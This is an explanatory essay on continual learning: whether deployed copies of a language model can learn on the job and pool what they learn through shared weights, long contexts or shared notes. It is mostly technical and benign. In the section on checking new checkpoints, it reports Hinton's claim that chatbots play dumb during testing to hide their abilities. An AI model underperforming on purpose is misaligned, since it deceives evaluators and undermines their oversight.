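# Continual learning as the obstacle to pooling what deployed copies of an AI model learn

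## The claim that copies of a model can learn at work and share the result

Continual learning, in machine learning, means learning new things one after another while keeping what was learned before. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly stop doing this once their developers release them. This matters because many people claim that a company will one day run thousands of copies of one model at once, that each copy will learn from its job, and that all of them will then have whatever any one of them has learned. No human workforce can do this. A hospital with 500 nurses has to train each of them, and what one nurse works out on a night shift reaches the others only through conversation or written notes, if it reaches them at all.

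The claim relies on the fact that a digital file can be copied perfectly. It also assumes that a deployed model can permanently store what it learns at work without damaging what it already knows.

### Weights, copies and context

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simulated neurons pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, explained in a WBUR radio interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), that learning changes these strengths and that the basic problem is deciding whether each one should go up or down.

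Gradient descent is the standard answer. During training the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step against its own slope:

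w_new = w_old − η · g

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2.00, its slope is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves to 1.94. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text. People write the code that tells the network how to learn, as Hinton put it in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and the network extracts its structure from the data, so nobody writes the resulting knowledge in by hand.

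Using the finished model is a separate activity, which engineers call inference. The model uses its weights to produce output text from input text, and the weights don't change. A copy is one running instance of the model, and every copy of a given version has the same weights. Copies differ in their context, which is the text and other input that a copy can attend to during a session, up to a maximum length known as the context window. If a user tells a copy that her firm writes the day before the month, the copy will write dates that way for the rest of the session. This change in behaviour without a change in weights is called in-context learning. When the session ends, the context is lost unless other software has saved it, and the next copy starts without the information about the firm's date format.

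Brains have no separate periods for learning and use. In his 2023 *New Yorker* profile of Hinton, which Scanlan later annotated, Joshua Rothman describes how connections between neurons strengthen or fade with every action and thought.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton's case for the superiority of digital minds starts from two kinds of computer. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. This takes a lot of energy and requires precise manufacturing, but it lets exactly the same model run on many machines and survive the loss of any of them. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a model immortal. An analog computer could run on very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, but its knowledge would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them. He calls this kind of computation mortal and says brains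 work this way.

Knowledge can pass from one mortal machine to another only by imitation, with a younger machine learning to produce the outputs of the older one. Engineers use the same method between digital models, usually to make a small model from a large one, and call it distillation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a large model that is shown a picture of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.06 to "wolf", 0.02 to "fox", 0.0001 to "cat" and one in ten billion to "turtle". The small model trains to reproduce all of these probabilities, so it also learns that dogs resemble wolves far more than turtles, which it would not have learned from the answer "dog" alone. A human pupil gets only sentences and the occasional demonstration, not her teacher's probabilities, which is why Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

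Identical digital copies can share what they learn much faster than people can. Thousands of copies each look at a different dataset and work out how they would change their weights to absorb it. The copies average these changes, and every copy applies the average. In a 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton called this procedure "very democratic" and said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, after which each benefits from the experience of all the others. *Hinton*, an unofficial set of notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits per sentence for human speech. By those figures, a single exchange between copies carries as much information as ten billion sentences, which a person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say.

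That comparison overstates the machines' advantage because it measures only the capacity of the channel. Much of the data sent may be repetition or noise, whereas one short sentence, such as "the bridge is closed", can change a listener's plans for the day. Even if we divided the figure by a thousand to account for this, each exchange would still carry the equivalent of ten million sentences.

For fifty years, Hinton had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. On a panel recorded in October 2023 by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT (CBMM, 2023), he said that while thinking about energy-saving analog computers that spring, he had realized that digital models, with their identically behaving copies, might be better than brains. He suggested that digital intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved and that people had to create it. Another panelist,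 the Caltech computer vision researcher Pietro Perona, listed among the machines' "unfair advantages" that they can transfer what they have learned to one another as batches of parameters (weights), "which we cannot do".

### Bostrom's list and Patel's economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included this idea among the advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines far more intelligent than humans. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, lists the software advantages as easy and harmless editing, unlimited duplication, well-aligned goals as a result of the duplication, and, "at least for some forms of AI", shared memories. Whether a digital mind can share memories depends on how its builders made it. Duplication alone isn't enough, because copies stop being alike once they start to have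 different experiences.

The value of sharing depends on what limits research. In the discussion under the summary, one reader argued that human science suffers less from a shortage of able people than from a failure to spread what they find, because the researchers in a field can read only so many papers between them and most results go unnoticed. Other readers replied that the easy discoveries had already been made and the remaining ones were harder. The thread contains little data that could settle the disagreement. If the first reader was even partly right, a workforce in which every finding reached everyone would achieve far more than would be expected from its size. If the others were right, the gain would be smaller, because even perfect communication would not make the remaining discoveries easy.

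In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the show, wrote that once models can learn on the job as people do, they will spread through the economy in many different roles and, unlike people, combine what they learn across all their copies. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at the same time. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

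Most of the essay, however, explains why this had not happened. Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated the models five out of ten and complained that they did not get better over time. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, but rewriting a model's instructions never produced the same growth. Within a session, a model's suggestions did improve after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs himself, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models of this type. Much stronger models have since replaced the mid-2025 ones he rated, but the loss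 at the end of a session results from fixed weights, not from a weakness in those particular models.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the gap was one of degree. People at work mostly notice that something has gone well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could in principle do the same. In his view, the models of the time could not judge their own work reliably and learned too little from each example. He doubted that the lack of learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks, since the models of 2025 often failed for simpler reasons, such as confusion or poor planning. He added that the rapid rise Patel forecast may be slow, even after somebody has found the method, if learning from few examples turns out to need a lot of computing.

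### Pooling in training and learning in deployment

Hinton's description is already true of training. Developers spread the work over many processors, and in the simplest arrangement each processor holds the same weights. With K processors, each one takes its own batch of text and computes its own gradient, g_1 to g_K. The processors exchange these and all make the same step:

w_new = w_old − η · (g_1 + … + g_K) / K

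If the batches are the same size, the average of the separate gradients equals the gradient of the average loss over all the text. The step is therefore the same, apart from small rounding errors, as the one a single huge processor would take after reading everything. If the weight is again 2.00, and the slope is 0.6 on one processor's batch and −0.2 on another's, the first processor alone would lower the weight and the second alone would raise it. The average slope is 0.2, so both processors lower the weight to 1.98, which is the correct direction for the two batches combined.

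The exactness depends on conditions that hold during training. All the processors start each step from the same weights, and they exchange gradients before any of them moves on. The developer has chosen the data, and the right answer to every prediction is already in the text, as the next word.

Deployment is different because the copies that serve customers run inference on a checkpoint, a version of the weights that the developer saved before release. They compute no gradients from their conversations, so they have nothing to average. For the claim about deployment to hold, the copies' work after release must lead to changes in the shared weights.

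Hinton's evidence comes from training. He says GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person because of the averaging of weight changes. This is a sound explanation of how they acquired their knowledge before release, but it does not show whether they keep learning afterwards. His popular talks conflate the two. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share at once?") disputes his picture of 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned. According to the article, language models do not learn in real time. Their weights change when a developer prepares a new version, and a chatbot that seems to learn from a user is drawing on stored conversation while its weights remain the same.

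The critique is right on that point, but some of its other objections are weaker. One is that different machines do not compute bit-identical results. This is true, but training runs on many processors have the same rounding differences, and the averaging still works. Another is that one server's data might push a weight down while another's pushes it up. This happens all the time in training, as with the two slopes above. The difficulty becomes serious when copies have trained separately for a while and become forks, meaning that their weights now differ from the shared ones. Each fork has then computed its later gradients at a different starting point, so the equation above no longer applies, and combining the forks by arithmetic (merging) is not guaranteed to work.

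The claim also doesn't require copies to share what they learn "instantly". In his reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described a cruder arrangement in which the developer adds another round of training on new data every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Copies would not learn from moment to moment, but each day's model would include some of what all the copies had encountered the day before. The usefulness of this arrangement depends on how many of the lessons reach the shared weights, and at what cost. Some researchers want to do without batches. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They explain this aim in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

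### Five steps from a lesson to a shared model

A lesson from one job can reach every copy through the weights only if five things happen: the copy learns during the task; someone or something turns the work into a training signal; training changes the weights without making the model forget what it knew; the developer combines the lessons of many copies; and the developer checks and releases the new model. Suppose, for example, that a wholesaler of boat parts uses a copy of a model to prepare its invoices. In the first week, the accounts manager corrects it on three points: invoices to the port authority must carry a purchase order number, an order delivered to two sites needs two invoices, and a credit note must use the exchange rate from the original sale. A human clerk who starts the same day as the copy hears the same corrections.

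Current models are good at learning during a task. The manager's corrections stay in the copy's context, and by Wednesday its invoices follow all three rules. The clerk may need to be told twice, but she still knows the rules the following Monday without anyone having arranged it. The copy loses them when the session ends, unless a saved note restores them.

To go further, somebody has to establish which of the week's invoices were right. The manager's "no, two invoices" is a usable signal, but her silence about the other forty is not, since she may have approved them or may never have looked. A customer's payment six weeks later is some evidence, but it comes late, and customers sometimes pay incorrect invoices. Nobody has written down the right answers, as the text used in ordinary training does. The clerk manages with the same limited evidence. She sees an irritated email from the port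 authority, remembers which invoice it concerns, and works out what she did wrong. Greenblatt found this kind of self-checking unreliable in models. He also required the check to stay accurate even when training pushes the model to score well on it, which a clerk seldom has to worry about.

Suppose the developer now has good examples and trains the model on them. The equation is the same as before, but the weights that change to record the port authority's rule are also used for French grammar, tax law and everything else the model does. Training on narrow new material can damage those older abilities, and a large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The clerk faces no comparable risk, since learning about purchase orders does not weaken her French. She also needed to be told only once or twice, while training in small gradient steps may take many examples.

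Meanwhile, another copy has been doing the books of a builders' merchant, where it has learned that two deliveries go on a single invoice, the reverse of the wholesaler's rule. A model could hold both rules if its training examples made clear which firm each belonged to. Otherwise, pooling would blur them and leave both firms worse off. Some of the week's material should not be shared at all, such as the wholesaler's prices, which a competitor might extract from the shared model. Every copy could use more general lessons, perhaps the habit of asking a new client on the first day how it splits its invoices. The clerk separates the general from the local with little effort. She explains the rules to the colleague at the next desk, and if she changes employer she takes her skill with her but not the price list. But she can teach only a handful of people, while a model could share what it learned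 with every copy, so the advantage that Hinton describes would be very large at this step if the earlier steps had worked.

The same reach makes checking more important. If the copy has picked up a bad practice, say because the manager likes to backdate invoices, a release would carry it to every customer at once. So the developer has to test the new checkpoint before it replaces the old one, and keep the old one in case of trouble. Fixed weights make testing easier. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that one can freeze a model's weights and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people change their behaviour when they notice they are being measured. Tests of ability are harder, because according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he also says that chatbots will play dumb during testing to hide how smart they are. If the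 weights changed every day, each result would apply to a version about to be replaced, and the developer would have to test again before every release. A manager checks a sample of the clerk's invoices during the first few months, and anything she has learned wrongly affects only one firm's customers.

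## Learning with fixed weights: context, memory files and shared notes

By Wednesday, the copy that prepares the wholesaler's invoices follows all three of the manager's rules, although its weights have not changed since Monday. The copy's behavior changed through attention, the part of a language model that lets each new word depend on everything earlier in the context.

### How attention uses a session

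A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer it uses its weights to compute three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. The better the match, the larger the share of that token's value in the result:

share_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

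output = Σ_i share_i · v_i

Here q is the query, k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The division makes the shares add up to one. If three tokens have match scores (q · k_i / √d) of 3, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. When the copy begins another invoice to the port authority, the words of the manager's correction can match strongly, and their values then make the copy likely to write a purchase order number. One correction can be enough, because the weights don't have to change through many small gradient steps.

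Recomputing every key and value for each new word would be slow, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. When the session ends, the operator deletes the cache or moves it to cheaper storage in case the user returns. Restoring the cache lets the model continue that session, but it doesn't change the weights or pass any information to copies working for other customers.

The cache is large. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 sets of keys and values (called heads) with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At 2 bytes per number, and with a factor of 2 at the front because there is both a key and a value, one token takes up

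2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The cache for a million tokens therefore takes up about 328 GB. The model's weights take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the cache for a single session is bigger than the model after about 427,000 tokens. If the invoicing copy read and wrote 100,000 tokens each working day, after six months it would have accumulated 12.5 million tokens and a cache of about 4 TB.

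In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much space a model has per token in its weights and in its cache. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for 0.075 bits per training token. Its cache uses 327,680 bytes per token of context, about 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from context, since the cache can be recomputed from the text, which takes only a few bytes per token. But the hardware has to hold the whole cache entry for as long as the copy is using that token.

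### Accuracy as the context fills

More memory would not be enough, because models use long contexts less well than short ones. The attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose the manager's correction were a single token with a score of 8 and every other token had a score of 0. The correction would get 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. Real models do better because they have many heads and can learn much sharper matches, but irrelevant text still takes attention away from the correction.

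*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same amount of performance with each doubling of the length. Beyond that, their results diverged sharply, and some models' performance collapsed. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on average at every length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Nearly all were less accurate at the longer length, and many made up answers more often. GLM 4.5 Air gave made-up answers about entities that were not in the documents 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%. A copy with this fault that handles invoices might apply special terms that no customer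 had requested.

Where a lesson appears in the context also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results for three recent systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the context. Jev scored 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

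Most of these tests require a model to find something. Learning a job also requires working out rules from cases and knowing which instruction is current after several changes. *LEAPS* (2026) tests both abilities in 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at lengths up to 512,000 tokens. Performance on both declined significantly as the context grew, and models that performed similarly on recall tests differed on these. Models given further training for reasoning often did worse than their base models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Several leading models did well on the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but all of them failed badly as the researchers made the tasks harder. So a copy may be able to quote a correction from three weeks ago and still be poor at inferring the firm's habits from the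 invoices it has seen since.

Some of this decline may come from how developers train models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may get worse if it is trained at a small context length and served at a long one. But training at longer context lengths can also make models worse, at least smaller open ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models with different context window lengths, and the long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

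New designs may do better. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that picks out a few relevant parts of a huge memory instead of attending to all of it. The paper reports that the model's score on a question-answering test fell by only 8.8% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, while the ordinary model it was built from had collapsed by the time the context reached 512,000 tokens. This is the best evidence here that a very large context can stay usable, and 100 million tokens would cover the invoicing copy's six months eight times over. However, the test measured how well the model finds answers in a mass of text, not the inference and tracking that *LEAPS* found to be weak.

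### The same lessons in context and in weights

Within its limits, context is often a better place for a new lesson than the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They then tested what the model could do with the material.

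One set of material described invented celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole set in context, the model got nearly everything right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it chose names that it had seen as answers in training, whatever the question. Fine-tuning had trained it to continue a name with a description, which didn't help it produce the name from the description. In context, it could attend to both at once.

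Another set contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones so that the model could not already know the facts. Learning from context again worked better than fine-tuning on reversed statements and simple deductions (if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony), though its advantage was smaller this time. With fine-tuning alone, the model still got some reversals right, perhaps because other articles supported the same conclusions in other ways. Neither method did well on categories the model had read only one fact about.

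However, on some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of the same model did worse with the material in context than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the score in context. Fine-tuning often outperformed context when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model write out the implications of the material and added these to the training examples, which is one of the methods for moving context into weights.

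Their preliminary test of learning a procedure is the most relevant to learning a job. They invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, a bit like taking derivatives, and gave the model worked examples, either in its context or through fine-tuning. Context worked better when there were few examples, but adding more hardly changed performance in context, while fine-tuning kept improving. If that holds more widely, a copy can pick up the outline of a new procedure from a handful of cases in its context, but it will need weight updates to benefit much from further cases. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from one 2024 model and an artificial task.

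### Notes that outlast a session

A lesson can outlast a session if somebody writes it down and another session reads it. The simplest way is to keep a memory file. At the end of the day the copy writes "invoices to the port authority need a purchase order number" in the file, and the software puts the file into the context the next morning. When the notes outgrow the context, the software stores them separately and searches them for each task, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A skill file contains instructions for a whole type of task and sometimes a program to carry out part of it. Any model that can read can use all of these, and people can inspect, correct or delete them, which nobody can do with a single lesson inside the weights.

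Shared notes also let many copies use what one of them learns. If every copy can search the same store, a rule that one copy writes is available to the rest a minute later, without training or arithmetic on weights. This is slower and cruder than Hinton's exchange of a trillion bits. Each copy must search for the note, recognize that it applies, and use part of its context to read it.

Writing notes loses information. When a session nears the limit of its context, coding tools replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel complained that Anthropic's coding assistant would then undo an optimization they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the reason should go in a code comment, where the model will find it whenever it considers changing that line.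 This is sensible, but somebody has to know in advance which reasons will matter. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that Zahn and Chana measured a 60% loss of facts through compaction, and that some instructions on how to behave disappeared without notice.

### A shared notebook in a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company, tested its product Spark, a store of notes that many copies of a model can use. They have released their data and test software. In the test, which uses a simulated bank from the public benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent talks to a customer played by another model and uses tools to change the bank's records. It succeeds if the records end up in exactly the right state. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Strong models typically succeed in about a quarter of attempts, and even with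 the crucial documents placed in the context, the best reach only about 40%.

The agent tried each of 97 tasks four times. In the baseline condition, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. In the second condition, it found out after each conversation whether it had succeeded, then wrote a note. If it had failed, the note could only be a warning of the form "when the customer does this, do not do that", since the agent had no way to know the right answer. In the third condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and turned it into a rule of the form "when this happens, then do that". A program rejected the note if any crucial detail was missing.

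The agent could save notes only after the conversation, so that a confident mistake in the middle would not enter the store. If a new rule resembled an old one but required a different action, the agent was to write a single rule with two branches and say what distinguished the cases. The store could therefore hold both the boat-parts wholesaler's rule for double deliveries and the builders' merchant's opposite rule. In the next attempt, the agent had to search the notes itself, because the software never added them to its context automatically.

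The results below are for the open-weight model Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. In two of the conditions, each model read the finished notes that the other had made from corrections, and wrote none of its own.

| Model | What it could use besides the policy documents | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | nothing | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
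| Mistral Large | own notes from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | own notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | nothing | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | own notes from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

The notes clearly helped with tasks that the models had never solved without memory. With corrections, Mistral solved 22 of 84 such tasks and Sonnet solved 28 of 57. The notes did little harm on the 13 tasks that Mistral could already solve. It still solved 10 or 11 of them, about what chance variation would produce. Sonnet also gained from the notes of a much weaker model, because the two had solved different tasks. But notes don't always transfer well. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work, MemCollab, in which one model's notes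 made another perform worse than it did with none.

By the fourth attempt, Mistral had received the correct actions for every task it had failed, up to three times over, but it still succeeded on only 23 of the 97 tasks. Sonnet succeeded on 48. In the remaining failures, the agent either did not find the note, did not see that it applied, or could not carry out the steps. The success rate reached only about 40% even with the right documents already in context, which suggests that trouble carrying out the steps explains a good part of these failures. When Mistral solved a task with its notes from corrections, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, against 61% with no memory, although the successes without memory were concentrated on a few easy tasks. With notes from success and failure alone, it repeated 88% of its successes, but it had far fewer to repeat.

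It is also unclear how much the agents learned beyond the answers to these particular tasks. Tablan and colleagues argue that the store is more than an answer sheet because the simulated customer behaves differently each time, the agent has to recognize the situation, and the notes worked for a different model. The last argument is weak, because the other model faced the same 97 tasks and an answer sheet in plain English would have helped it too. The first attempts are better evidence. The agents attempted every task once before attempting any a second time, so by the later tasks in that first round the store already held dozens of lessons from earlier ones. Yet first attempts succeeded only slightly more often than attempts without memory (9 successes against 6 for Mistral, 26 against 22 for Sonnet), so lessons from one task did little or nothing for the others. Tablan and colleagues suspect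 that the benchmark is responsible, because each task depends on its own rule, and they say that they did not test new types of task.

Mistral scored 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, well above the 17.0% it reached with its own. But Sonnet's notes were complete from the start, while Mistral began the run with its own notes from an empty store. Mistral's fourth attempt in that run, when it scored 24% (23 of 97), is a fairer comparison with the 28.9%. Each condition was run only once, so a gap of that size could be chance.

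Other systems use a different source for the verdict or a different form for the notes. ReasoningBank, which Tablan and colleagues call the closest predecessor of their second condition, uses a language model to judge whether attempts succeeded or failed, and draws general strategies from both. Its developers reported gains in web browsing and coding. The language model can misjudge an attempt, whereas the verdicts in Tablan and colleagues' experiment were always correct. A real firm doesn't have perfect verdicts, and it usually doesn't have a list of the correct actions either.

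### Where written lessons run out

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to a series of changing tasks. Two of them leave the weights fixed and change only text. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a playbook of lessons and edits it by adding or dropping entries. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best.

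Learning stored as text can also be lost. When the model moved from questions about company finances to questions about biology, GEPA's new instructions wiped out almost all of the large gain it had made on finance, and ACE lost ground too. This happened because each method kept a single text and improved it for the current task. The forgetting is less serious than forgetting in the weights, because the old instructions still exist and the software could restore them for financial questions.

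GEPA learned facts that had changed on Wikipedia better than any other method in the comparison, by writing them down. Its score on these facts reached 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 because the procedure rewarded only the new ones. One method that trained the weights did much worse on the unchanged facts, so the drop doesn't show that learning through text is generally worse than training the weights.

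ACE also helped with chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. This test used a larger model, Qwen-32B, and the playbook raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, the model nearly always failed, with or without the playbook.

Storing lessons as text worked worst on a task with no clear rules. The model read companies' annual reports in order from 2015 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report gives little indication of this, and anything that can be learned lies in faint patterns across many reports. ACE fitted past years but failed on later ones. GEPA produced textbook advice on financial analysis, and its predictions got worse. A method that trained the weights while keeping them close to their earlier state did better, and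 its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. That figure is uncertain because hardly any future years were left to test on towards the end of the series, and one of them was 2020, when the pandemic upset the markets. An 8-billion-weight model may also be a poor test of what text can do, since Lampinen and colleagues found a small model weaker at learning in context. Still, the result fits the idea that some lessons consist of many slight adjustments that nobody can put into words.

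### Whether context and notes are enough

Some people think that copies will never need to change their weights to learn a job. Patel presents their argument but rejects it. If new employees take six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of experience in its context, and developers have been extending context windows quickly. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth at 30 times a year and treats very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, if better hardware and algorithms make them affordable. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its writer admits they did not search the literature thoroughly.

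Nathan Lambert made the argument in his AI newsletter, *Interconnects*, in a direct reply to Patel in August 2025. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought models were already very good at picking up subtle context, but hardly anyone had given them enough of it. He knew of nobody who had collected everything relevant to their job in a form a model could read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that all the writing on *Interconnects* came to 500,000 tokens, which would fit into the context windows of some models of the time. Lambert thought that if every post were labelled by topic and success, a model could easily give useful advice on the next one. He expected better handling of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

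Lambert is probably right that missing context explains many disappointments. Patel's editors had watched the audience's reactions for months, while his models had received a few paragraphs of instructions. But 500,000 tokens is in the range where *ATLAS* found that models diverge and *LEAPS* found that they get worse at learning patterns. Lambert wants advice on why some posts succeed and others don't, which depends on a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of documents, much like the share prices.

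Patel objects to both long contexts and notes, for different reasons. Against long contexts, he argues that a cache cannot keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. He says people instead compress experience into intuitions, and suggests that this compression helps them generalize. The memory calculation supports his argument for models built like Llama 3 70B, but less so for designs such as MSA. Patel himself mentions several ways of shrinking the cache and doubts that architecture is the main bottleneck. His argument about cache growth also doesn't apply to notes, which take up almost no storage. Infinite Faculty's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a limit that applies to both approaches, which is that only so much material fits into one context at a time. However large a shared store grows, each copy will read only the few notes that its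 search returns.

Patel returns to his example of saxophone students to argue against relying on notes. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he claims that no matter how many beginners wrote a text together, it would not let the last of them play well on the first attempt, because experience has to accumulate in a brain. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important.

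Mowshowitz was not so sure. The student in the story reads a page or two, while a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens and look up millions more. It can also write programs, and people can restart it from the same state as often as they like. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This is a good answer for any skill that somebody can program, since a copy would only need to run the program, but it does not help with skills that nobody knows how to program, such as judging when an irritated customer is about to leave. Unlike the saxophone beginner, who has no trained lips or fingers, a language model already has most of the abilities that office work requires, so a note may only need to indicate which one to use.

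Few of these jobs consist entirely of skills that, like playing the saxophone, are hard to teach in writing. The boat-parts wholesaler's three rules fit into three lines, and the experiments give good reason to think that text can carry a fact, a rule tied to a recognizable situation, or a short procedure from one session to another, and even from one model to another. Such notes work less reliably than one would expect with an employee who had read them, and there is little evidence that they help in situations they don't describe. In the one direct comparison, which used a small model, text did badly at conveying weak patterns spread over many cases.

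Skills that improve through long practice remain largely untested. The bank's agents had four attempts at each task, and the Gmail chains had at most ten steps, whereas a clerk handles thousands of invoices and many phone calls in the first six months. None of these studies ran the saxophone experiment, in which a long line of copies would practise something hard to describe, leave notes for their successors, and then compete with a model whose weights had been trained on the same practice. The test with the invented mathematical procedure comes closest, and there performance stopped improving after a few examples in context but kept improving with training.

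## Turning everyday work into a training signal

After six months, the copy that prepares the wholesaler's invoices has produced a log of thousands of invoices and the searches, drafts and emails behind them. A clerk would have become much better at the job in that time. To get a similar improvement in the weights, the developer has to train the model on the log. But the log includes invoices that the port authority sent back, and a model trained to predict each next word, as in ordinary training, would learn to reproduce those too. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rejects this kind of training because nobody gets better at a job by memorizing a transcript of every day.

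The log doesn't show which results were good. It also doesn't show which of the copy's actions produced each result, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### Five kinds of feedback

Ratings are the easiest signal to use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a thumbs up costs the developer nothing, whereas paid annotators are expensive. But a thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong with the answer, and many users never give a rating.

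The user's next message often contains more information. Models tend to correct themselves after reading a complaint, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on the difference the complaint makes, using real conversations without ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found such messages less useful. Although most complaints followed an unsatisfying answer, training on them improved scores on MTBench, a common test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark. The study also treated every complaint as being about the latest answer, although a user may be returning to an earlier one.

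Politeness also makes people's replies hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a language model with 32 billion weights write thousands of reactions of known kinds and then classify them. The model mistook half of its politely unhappy reactions and half of its sarcastic ones for approval.

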